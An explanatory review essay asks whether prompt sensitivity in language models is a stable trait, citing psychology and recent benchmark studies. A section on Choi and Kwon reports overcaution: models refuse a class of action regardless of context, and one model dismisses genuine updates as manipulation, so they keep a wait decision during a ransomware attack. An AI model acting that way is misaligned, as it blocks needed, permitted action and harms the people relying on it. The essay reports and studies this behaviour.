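No one appears to have independently replicated the MTI yet. Jeong promises to release the full scenarios and scoring scripts in a public repository, which would let others find out why the Reactivity scores match only the length differences. Jeong's website for *Model Medicine* lists the MTI as version 0.2, with pilot testing in preparation, and doesn't mention the April paper's results for ten models.

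Jeong plans to address several of the gaps by having people check the automatic scoring, testing large commercial models, and comparing base and tuned pairs from at least three or four model families. More pairs would show whether tuning usually lowers Reactivity on this measure or whether Llama 3.1 is unusual. The planned experiment with several Cores and Shells matters more for the claim that Reactivity belongs to the model, since it could separate the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt.

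## Is reactivity stable enough to be a trait?

A model's reactivity on one kind of question is probably stable enough to measure. There is much less evidence that the same models are the most reactive on every task, as a general trait would require. Personality psychologists faced a similar problem, because people's behaviour also varies greatly between situations.

### Traits and situations

Psychologists infer a trait from a tendency that recurs across situations, even if the behaviour differs each time. An agreeable person might comfort a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) traces this idea to Gordon Allport, who argued for it in 1937.

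In 1968, Walter Mischel challenged the idea of broad traits. He pointed out that people's behavior in one situation only weakly predicts their behavior in another, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.30.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that much of this variation follows *if–then patterns*. One child might become aggressive if other children tease him but not if an adult scolds him, while another does the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average, and each pattern could recur week after week. The stable feature of each child is then the link between situation and response.

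William Fleeson describes a trait as a distribution of states. In a 2001 study, people reported their behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. A typical person was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, but people differed consistently in how outgoing they were on average. They also differed consistently in how much their behaviour varied, and those whose extraversion varied more reacted more strongly to situational cues. This is a close precedent for treating reactivity as a trait.

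Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, summarize these ideas in a formula:

behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise.

A researcher has to observe the same person in the same situation more than once to separate the response from the noise. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, could not do this with their data. They had GPT-4o score 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 users, on 26 psychological scales. The *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, averaged 0.27, so about 73% of the variance was within people.

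That 73% combines real responses to the setting with errors in scoring. Harry and colleagues argue that it isn't just error, partly because all 26 scales gave similar results, but scales with similar amounts of error would do the same. Scores from the study's two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same scale, so the error could be large. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by running the same prompt several times.

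### How a tendency to vary can be stable

A model's answers can be unstable while its tendency to change them is stable. A researcher could test for this stability by measuring how often two models change their answers under one set of rewordings, then repeating the test with new questions and new rewordings.

| Model | Answers changed, first test | Answers changed, second test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21% |
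| B | 5% | 6% |

No one could rely on a single answer from Model A, but its tendency to change answers is as stable as Model B's. To call this tendency a general trait, researchers would need to show four things:

- A model gets a similar score when someone repeats the test with new questions and wordings.
- Models keep roughly the same order across tasks and kinds of change.
- The score provides information about a model that its ability does not.
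- The score predicts behaviour outside the test.

### Is the test simply unreliable?

A rival interpretation is that changing answers reveal a problem with the test and nothing lasting about the model. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, treats variation across equivalent wordings as a failure of *parallel-forms reliability*, the consistency of scores between equivalent versions of a test. Lin cites a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had expressed.

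Poor reliability also limits what a test can predict, because the observed correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. For comparison, a standard personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks.

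Personality tests of language models illustrate Lin's concern. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave models two questionnaires with a total of 71 statements to rate from 1 to 5. They presented the statements in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3.

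A model that rates a statement 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. Variation of this size is a problem for anyone who wants a precise score, but it doesn't mean the model's apparent personality keeps reversing.

The models answered the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so reordering the statements also changed which earlier answers the model saw before each one. Without this history, reordering introduced no variability. Paraphrasing is a closer test of prompt sensitivity as defined here. It increased variability beyond the effect of reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not significantly in the 19 smaller ones.

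Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effect of irrelevant wording with that of a change that should matter. They had 13 open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) answer two questionnaires while playing each of five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's description, the task instruction, the statement and the symbols for the options (such as 1–5 or A–E). This gave 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and statement.

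The study used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the probabilities of the five ratings moved between prompts. If a new set of symbols moves 40% of the probability from a rating of 3 to a rating of 4, the distance is 0.4. On the Big Five personality questionnaire, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen model.

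Schwager and colleagues then calculated

artifact share = variation explained by the four equivalent parts / (that variation + variation explained by the persona).

The artifact share was above 50% for most models and statements, and even the 14-billion-parameter models exceeded 50% on some statements. This is a demanding threshold, since at 50% the persona explains as much as the other four parts combined. The researchers acknowledge that the personas may have included too little information about the traits, which would raise the artifact share. They also used the probabilities of the option symbols instead of written answers, so some of the variation may come from the scoring method.

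These studies are good evidence against treating one questionnaire score as a model's personality. They don't rule out reactivity as a trait, because a test of reactivity is meant to measure the same variation that counts as error when measuring a model's extraversion. Lin's reading and the trait view are therefore compatible, as long as the amount of variation is repeatable.

### Does the amount of variation repeat?

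A researcher could test this by randomly splitting the questions and rewordings in half, calculating each model's sensitivity on both halves, and correlating the scores. Rerunning identical prompts at temperature 0 would be a poor substitute. Lin notes that this setting gives near-perfect consistency but may be the least representative of ordinary use. Jeong used temperature 0 for the Reactivity scores, so a retest would need new prompts.

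There is reason to expect good repeatability on a large benchmark. With 12 prompts, a question's PromptSensiScore (PSS) lies between 0 and 0.55, so the standard deviation across questions cannot exceed about 0.27. With 200 questions, the standard error of a model's average is then at most 0.27/√200, or about 0.019. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is at least

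0.05² / (0.05² + 0.019²) ≈ 0.87.

That would be as good as most personality tests for people. The estimate assumes the new prompts resemble the old ones. It may not hold if they differ, because a single unusual template could affect some models much more than others.

The results from Schwager and colleagues partly test whether reactivity is stable. Among their 13 models, those that moved most on one questionnaire tended to move most on the other. The rank correlation between the average distances on the two questionnaires is about 0.70, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. But both questionnaires were tested with the same personas and kinds of rewording, so this is weaker evidence about entirely new prompts.

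A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Retesting Phi-4 with Mehta's JSON prompts would probably show the same large drop in accuracy, but this would confirm that the model consistently adds code fences, not that it generally tends to change its answers.

The score may also depend on the software around the model. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave personality questionnaires to four models and to two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, that both ran on GPT-4o-mini. Scores varied little over five neutral trials, but they shifted when the prompt described a location or a life event such as losing a job. Adding a location typically lowered GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score by about 2 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. The score fell by about 4 to 6 points in CAMEL, and by nearly 20 in AutoGen for several locations.

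Each prompt told the model to consider the situation, so some of these shifts may have occurred because the model was following that instruction. Even so, the same model reacted very differently in different systems. A company can't assume that a model's reactivity score will still apply once it has built the model into a product.

### Do models keep the same order?

A score can be perfectly repeatable on each task and still not reflect a general trait. Suppose two models change their answers at the following rates when someone rewords the prompt.

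| Model | Science questions | Requests for advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 5% | 15% |

Each rate is the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a task effect and the remainder, called the *interaction*. The overall average is 15%. Both models and both tasks also average 15%, so the model and task effects are zero. The interaction is 10 points up or down in every case, so it accounts for all the variation. Knowing which model is A and which is B would not help anyone predict which is more reactive on a third task.

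If reactivity were a general trait, Model A might have scored 5% and 15% on the two tasks and Model B 15% and 25%. Model B would then be 10 points more reactive on both tasks, and the interaction would be zero.

The reversal in the table could still be a stable characteristic. If it recurred in every retest, Model A would have an if–then pattern of being steady on science questions and reactive when asked for advice. A developer who wanted to use Model A for only one of these purposes could not see this pattern from its 15% average.

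In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal among recent models working as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using software tools. They took 25 tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from the Toolathlon benchmark, which covers work across software applications. They removed, added or falsified information given to the agent, such as the user's request or the description of a tool, and measured what percentage of its original score each model lost.

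| Model | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8% | 11.6% |

The two models' average losses differ by less than 2 points, but their losses on each benchmark differ by more than 13 points, and the model that loses more on one benchmark loses less on the other. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between losses on the two benchmarks is about 0.05.

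This is only weak evidence against a general trait, partly because each score depends on few tasks. Kimi-K3's original Toolathlon score of 32% corresponds to 8 of 25 tasks. With one more success, its loss would have been 36%, and with one fewer, 18%. Errors of this size could hide a real correlation. Many of the edits also removed or falsified information the agent needed, so the losses partly measure how well models cope with missing or false information.

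Other comparisons also give low correlations:

- Chatterjee and colleagues' eight models came in almost unrelated orders for template changes and for paraphrased open-ended requests.
- Zhuo and colleagues found Qwen1.5-14B steady on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but the most sensitive model on MATH.
- *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. A model's scores on a task typically varied by 2–6% of their average across prompts, but by 30–45% on some tasks for the BGE models.

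Romanou and colleagues' results for eight models give slightly more support to the view that reactivity is a stable trait. The rank correlations between accuracy losses from word errors, padding and added context are about 0.16 to 0.35. Most models lost so little accuracy from paraphrasing that ranking them by that loss means little.

Low correlations between single tasks would not be fatal, since Mischel found low correlations for people too. A weak general tendency becomes easier to detect when researchers average over many situations. If the average correlation between two tasks is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* tasks is

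reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.30, ten tasks give a reliability of 0.81. With *r* = 0.05, they give only 0.34, and it would take about 45 tasks to reach 0.70. Xu and colleagues tested only ten models, too few to tell these possibilities apart, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models could still have a general trait as strong as those of people, but no one has shown that they do.

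### Questions of fact and questions of belief

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with questions about political opinions and values. It tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three datasets of each type, at temperature 0. The models had to choose one labelled option. Consistency on a question is the share of prompts that produced the most common answer, so a model that chose B under eight of ten prompts would score 0.8.

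| Kind of change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The consistency figures for reordered options are doubtful. A model's most common answer to a factual question is at least as frequent as the correct one, so its consistency can't be lower than its accuracy across prompts. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models answered fewer than half of the reordered questions correctly, which would be surprisingly low for tests such as ARC.

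One possible explanation is that the program compared option letters. A model that keeps choosing the same option would then look inconsistent when that option moves from A to D. The paper describes tracking the correct answer when options move, but belief questions have no correct answer. Without option reordering, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for belief questions, so the gap is smaller but still there.

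Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness "is not a single model trait". They found that the effect of the kind of prompt change depended strongly on both the model and the dataset. Of the four models, Qwen had the highest test statistic for this effect on ARC but the lowest on all three belief datasets.

But that statistic measures how unequally the seven kinds of change affect a model, so it doesn't rank the models by reactivity. A model that was equally inconsistent under all seven would score near zero. The figures for each dataset as a whole are identical to those for Gemma alone, so at least one set is probably mislabelled. The same analysis found a significant difference between the models overall, and Qwen was generally the most stable. A general tendency can exist alongside a strong interaction, and four models are too few to show which matters more.

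### Is it separate from ability?

A trait can correlate with ability and still be worth measuring, but a separate score would add nothing if accuracy explained all the differences in reactivity. This is hard to judge from raw scores because a model's accuracy limits how high its PSS can be.

Rating scales have a similar ceiling. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave steadier ratings, but also more extreme ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with an average of *m* cannot have a standard deviation above √[(*m* − 1)(5 − *m*)]. The limit is 2 when the average is 3, but only 0.62 when it is 4.9. As the researchers acknowledge, larger models may therefore look steadier partly because more extreme ratings have less room to vary.

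Qin and colleagues used a measure that avoids this ceiling and still found that larger models within a series were less sensitive. Schwager and colleagues found the same trend for Llama and Qwen, but not for Gemma or Ministral. On the Big Five questionnaire, the average distance between equivalent prompts was 0.54 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.64 for the larger one.

Schwager and colleagues add that some small models, such as the 1-billion-parameter Llama, barely reacted to certain parts of the prompt because they failed to process them. A weak model that ignores an instruction and a strong model that understands two versions of it equally well could both get low reactivity scores. Calling both Anchored would hide this difference in ability.

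Models of similar ability provide the clearest evidence that ability doesn't fully explain reactivity. Xu and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between general capability and robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, but Pro lost 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents while Flash lost 46.6%. On Toolathlon, however, Pro lost 24.7% and Flash lost 23.6%. Ability can't explain the large gap on APEX-Agents, and a general difference in reactivity would have produced a gap on Toolathlon too.

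### Does it predict other behaviour?

A useful reactivity score would help a developer predict how a model will behave in settings the test didn't cover. Jeong's after-the-fact comparisons with games don't show that the MTI can do this. A better study would publish its predictions before testing them. For example, researchers could measure reactivity on science questions and predict which models will change their advice most when customers reword a request. They would also need to check whether the score predicts these changes better than accuracy alone.

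Zhang and colleagues studied the Big Five more directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, then looked for features that were active mainly for one side. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After they paraphrased the text, the numbers were 349 and 20, so the feature didn't depend on particular words.

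Strengthening or weakening these features while the model was running shifted its choices in a separate set of situations and changed its behaviour on social tasks that were not personality tests. Changing one internal feature and seeing effects in several settings is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation between test scores.

This study used only one 8-billion-parameter model and did not examine reactivity. A similar experiment could look for a feature that makes a model change more of its answers when prompts are reworded, then test whether strengthening it has the same effect on science questions, programming and advice. If each task depended on a different feature, reactivity would look more like a collection of separate tendencies than a single trait.

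## When is reacting to the prompt useful, and when is it a fault?

Changing an answer is useful when the new prompt gives a reason to answer differently, and a fault when it doesn't. Jeong's claim that neither end of the Reactivity scale is better is therefore plausible only for a score that mixes the two kinds of change.

### Warranted and unwarranted changes

Suppose someone asks which antibiotic an adult with strep throat should normally take first. The standard answer is penicillin. Replacing "strep throat" with its medical name, "streptococcal pharyngitis", should not change the answer. But if the prompt adds that the patient once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, the answer should change to another antibiotic, such as azithromycin.

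The table shows four imaginary models, with the names Jeong proposed for combinations of stability and flexibility.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Allergy added | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | penicillin | penicillin | azithromycin | 1 of 2 |
| Rigid | penicillin | penicillin | penicillin | 0 of 2 |
| Volatile | penicillin | azithromycin | azithromycin | 2 of 2 |
| Erratic | penicillin | azithromycin | penicillin | 1 of 2 |

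The rigid model never changes its answer, so its sensitivity is zero, but it recommends penicillin to a patient who is dangerously allergic to it. Counting changes doesn't identify the best model either, because the adaptive and erratic models each changed one answer, even though the adaptive model was right both times and the erratic model was wrong both times.

Measuring two rates would distinguish these models. The *warranted-change rate* is how often a model gives the right new answer when the facts require one, and the *unwarranted-change rate* is how often its answer changes after a harmless rewording. In any setting where answers can be right or wrong, the ideal values are 100% and 0%, respectively.

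The trait view could still be right in practice if models that respond well to important facts also tend to overreact to wording. Suppose Model F has a warranted-change rate of 90% and an unwarranted-change rate of 20%, while Model A has rates of 60% and 5%. If a share *w* of prompt changes are important, the models' error rates on the changed prompts are

F: 0.10*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

A: 0.40*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*).

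Model F makes fewer errors than Model A when more than a third of the changes are important, and more errors when less than a third are. The better model would therefore depend on the setting, as Jeong argues. But a model with rates of 90% and 5% would be at least as good as both in every setting, so a developer would still have reason to treat Model F's 20% rate as a fault to fix.

### Failing to update

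Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, studied models that keep an answer when they should change it. In one scenario, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server when a routine compression job is due. The sensible response is to log it and wait for a person to review it. Then a monitor shows that the process has scrambled more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, which suggests ransomware. The right response is now to stop it immediately.

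Their main test used 351 dilemmas from PacifAIst, a safety benchmark, and 100 questions from each of two commonsense benchmarks. Each of 12 models answered every question twice, first without and then with an update that changed which option was best. The failure rate is the share of a model's initially correct answers that it kept after the update.

The mean failure rate was 32.4% on the safety questions and 15.1% on the commonsense questions. All 12 models failed more often on the safety questions, but the gap ranged from less than 1 point for Qwen3-32B to nearly 56 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy without the update poorly predicted the failure rate. On dilemmas about limited resources, every model scored above 90% before the update, yet failure rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%.

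Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the updates. People who checked a sample of them judged that 94.3% changed the best answer. A model that correctly kept its answer after one of the others would be counted as failing. This could account for a few points of the failure rate, though probably not for the whole gap between safety and commonsense. The safety updates may also have been harder to interpret or more open to dispute.

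To find out why models kept their answers, Choi and Kwon had a language model classify 121 written explanations of failures on the safety questions. In 76% of them, the tested model refused that kind of action regardless of the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its failures, compared with 3% for nine other models.

That distrust may sometimes be reasonable, since an attacker can also write a prompt claiming that circumstances have changed. Choi and Kwon acknowledge this, and add that they did not measure the opposite error of accepting updates too readily. A model that accepted every update could get a perfect score on their test. The results show that rigidity is a real problem, but they can't distinguish an adaptive model from a volatile one.

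The same study shows why software needs information about the situation to judge an action. Three filters that received only the proposed action caught none of 24 harmful choices, many of which were decisions to wait. A language model that also received the current state of the system caught all 24.

### The case for robustness

On the robustness view, unwarranted changes in a model's answers are a fault even when they rarely affect its average score. The first argument for this view is that users can't protect themselves. Someone who asks a question once sees one answer and can't tell that another wording would have produced a different one. A list of wordings to avoid wouldn't help much, since Cao and colleagues found that these wordings differ between models.

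The second argument is that fairness requires giving two people in the same situation the same recommendation, even if one writes formally and the other sounds anxious. Medicine provides some of the clearest tests of this, because researchers can hold the patient's condition fixed.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models about breast X-rays and then reworded the questions. The rewording changed 5–22% of answers about how suspicious an image looked and 3–38% of answers about breast density. The X-ray was the same each time, so these changes were unwarranted. Net accuracy moved only between −5.4 and +1.8 points, partly because most changes were from one wrong answer to another, which could still matter to a patient.

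Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, held the evidence fixed instead. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment with a positive or negative framing, such as whether it was safe or whether it was dangerous. Another model judged what each answer concluded about the treatment's effect. The conclusions agreed 72.0% of the time when the framing differed and 76.2% when the same positive question was asked twice.

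Framing therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points that appeared without any change in wording. The effect is statistically clear but fairly small, and reducing the variation between identical runs could improve consistency more. Yun and colleagues also found that inconsistency increased over longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one view. The framing effect did not differ significantly between technical and plain language.

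In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, a model was asked to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. It first diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) after the prompt's sentence structure changed. The two conditions need different treatment, so the changed answer could harm a patient who relied on it.

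The study's broader evidence is weak. It tested five older models on about 100 questions, and the share of valid responses fell by 4.6 to 5.8 points when the sentence structure changed. The conclusion calls a drop of this size a loss of accuracy, but a valid response isn't necessarily correct. Some replacements also changed the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. The abstract's warning about dangerous advice is reasonable, but these results don't show how often rewording produces it.

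Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They asked five models and ten physicians whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or receive a test or referral. They excluded cases where gender seemed medically relevant, then changed or removed the patient's gender in some versions of each remaining case. In other versions, they made the description more colourful or more uncertain.

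GPT-4o matched the majority of physicians on 91.7% of decisions about the original cases, slightly more than the 90.5% average for individual physicians. With a colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

A change of tone might affect the right decision, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of physicians made the same recommendation for both versions. The models' average accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. The physicians' steadiness isn't surprising, because the researchers had removed the cases where the majority recommendation changed. The comparison is more useful as evidence that the models changed their answers when the new description gave most physicians no reason to.

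*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) also reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe the case themselves. It used generated retellings and checked whether they preserved the facts. This finding and the results on tone support the fairness argument, since the way people describe an illness can affect the advice they get. But the five models in the triage study are fairly old, so its figures may not apply to current models.

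### Are people as sensitive as models?

One response to the robustness view is that people react to wording too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested this by giving people and models the same instructions for labelling texts. They expected "neutral" prompt changes, such as typos and synonyms, to leave people's answers much the same, and "sensitive" changes, such as new labels or added definitions, to affect them.

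Five open models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, because hiring them was expensive. Ten people labelled each text under each of ten prompts, and nobody saw more than one prompt for the same task.

The researchers measured how far changing the original prompt shifted the distribution of labels. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive, because there were only 10 human answers for each text and prompt, compared with 100 from each model. Even if a prompt change had no effect, two groups of answers would differ by chance, and the expected divergence is about ten times as large with 10 answers as with 100.

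Significance tests are more informative. The table shows which changes significantly moved people's answers.

| Change to the prompt | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | | |
| Order of the labels | yes | no |
| Typos in the labels | no | yes |
| Capital letters in the labels | no | no |
| Different conjunction | no | no |
| **Sensitive** | | |
| Different labels | yes | yes |
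| Added definitions | yes | no |
| Request for a confidence score | yes | no |
| Request for an explanation | not tested | no |
| Request to be careful | no | yes |

These tests probably find too many effects. They treat every answer as independent, but each person labelled 20 texts, so one unusually strict person could shift 20 answers at once.

People and models responded most alike when the labels themselves changed, which tended to shift both groups' answers. They differed on smaller edits. Capitalizing the labels shifted some models' offensiveness ratings a lot but had no significant effect on people's. Asking for care changed people's answers on the emotion task but barely affected the models'. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but each had a significant effect on people in one of the two tasks.

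Comparing a model with people can help show that a prompt change altered the task. If people also rate texts differently when the scale's labels change, a model whose ratings shift may be using the new scale. Researchers should then compare its ratings with those of people who saw the same labels, instead of counting the shift as an error.

The parallel with people can't show that a change is harmless, because people make mistakes too. Doctors can be inconsistent, for example, but a patient still has reason to want the same advice for the same symptoms. A widely used model can also repeat a mistake with far more people than one doctor sees.

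This experiment also provides little evidence about factual questions, since offensiveness and emotion are partly matters of judgement. And because different people saw each prompt, it can't show whether an individual would change an answer after a rewording.

### Deployment context and values

Context can also change the preferences a model expresses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The models answered either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

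For each question, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. They compared the effect of context with the effects of paraphrasing and temperature on one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

| What changed | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect on this model, and the evidence that paraphrasing had one is weak. Context clearly mattered more. Across all five models, the share of significant differences between contexts was also 37%.

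Trhlik and colleagues say that context also mattered more than the order of the options, but their main experiment didn't compare the two. They presented each pair of countries in both orders and kept only the choices that stayed the same, about 80% of the total. The discarded choices suggest that order matters too, although random sampling may have changed some of them.

It isn't always clear whether these shifts are faults. There is no correct answer about which country has better vibes, and a video script might reasonably reflect its audience's tastes. But life expectancy doesn't depend on what someone is writing, and 16 of the 50 comparisons between contexts on that question still showed significant differences. These are some of the clearest unwarranted changes in the study.

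A second experiment asked models to choose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, animals, money and AI. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but their trade-offs were less stable. A choice model can estimate the exchange rate between two outcomes, such as how much money a language model treats as equal in value to one life. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Between any two contexts, the rate typically differed by a factor of 1.55, which is a better guide to the effect of a single change.

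Some differences concerned safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who tested the model only with neutral prompts would have missed this ranking.

The researchers can't tell whether context changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user wanted to read. A change in guesses would fit the view that models use wording as evidence about the task, but it would not make every result acceptable, since the value of a life shouldn't depend on whether the user is writing an essay or a script. The practical lesson for developers is to test values in the contexts where people will use the model.

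### The trait view's reply

The trait view is strongest where several answers are acceptable. Someone who rewords a request for a slogan may want a different result, so a model that returned the same one would be less useful. But random sampling can also provide variety, without making the result depend on small details of the prompt. So even where variation is welcome, high prompt sensitivity may not be necessary. Jeong has not tested whether Fluid models do better creative work than Anchored ones.

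Advice is a better example, because the wording can show what a person knows and needs. A frightened patient may need a gentler and simpler reply than a doctor who asks about the same symptoms, but the medical recommendation should stay the same. The MTI would count the change in length as Reactivity, even if it was an improvement. In the triage results, changes in a patient's tone sometimes changed the models' recommendations too.

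Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) offer some evidence in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* that models adapt to social settings. They gave agents personality prompts, such as an instruction to be highly extroverted, and placed them in four kinds of conversation: making small talk, arguing over a refund, agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire, and responding to someone in distress. Personality differences, as rated by a language model, were clearest in the small talk and the artwork task.

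Han and colleagues interpret this as human-like flexibility. That is reasonable, but almost any capable model should speak differently in a refund dispute than in a conversation about failure. Both speakers were language models, and the study measured language, emotion, agreement and concessions, not whether a user was better off. It is therefore stronger evidence that models adapt than that more reactive models are more useful.

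The trait view also requires evidence that useful and unwanted reactions go together, because otherwise developers could keep one and remove the other. Three models appear in both the deployment context study and the safety update study, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Significant differences between contexts (country choices) | Failure to update (safety questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 43.8% |
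| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 77.6% |

If one general tendency explained both results, the models that shifted most between contexts should also have updated most readily. Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern, since it shifted least and most often failed to update. But Claude shifted more than Llama-3.3-70B and failed to update slightly more often. Three models and two very different tests can't settle the question, especially since a model whose choices are less random will produce more statistically significant differences. To settle it, researchers would need to measure warranted and unwarranted changes on the same questions, in enough models to see whether the two rates rise together.
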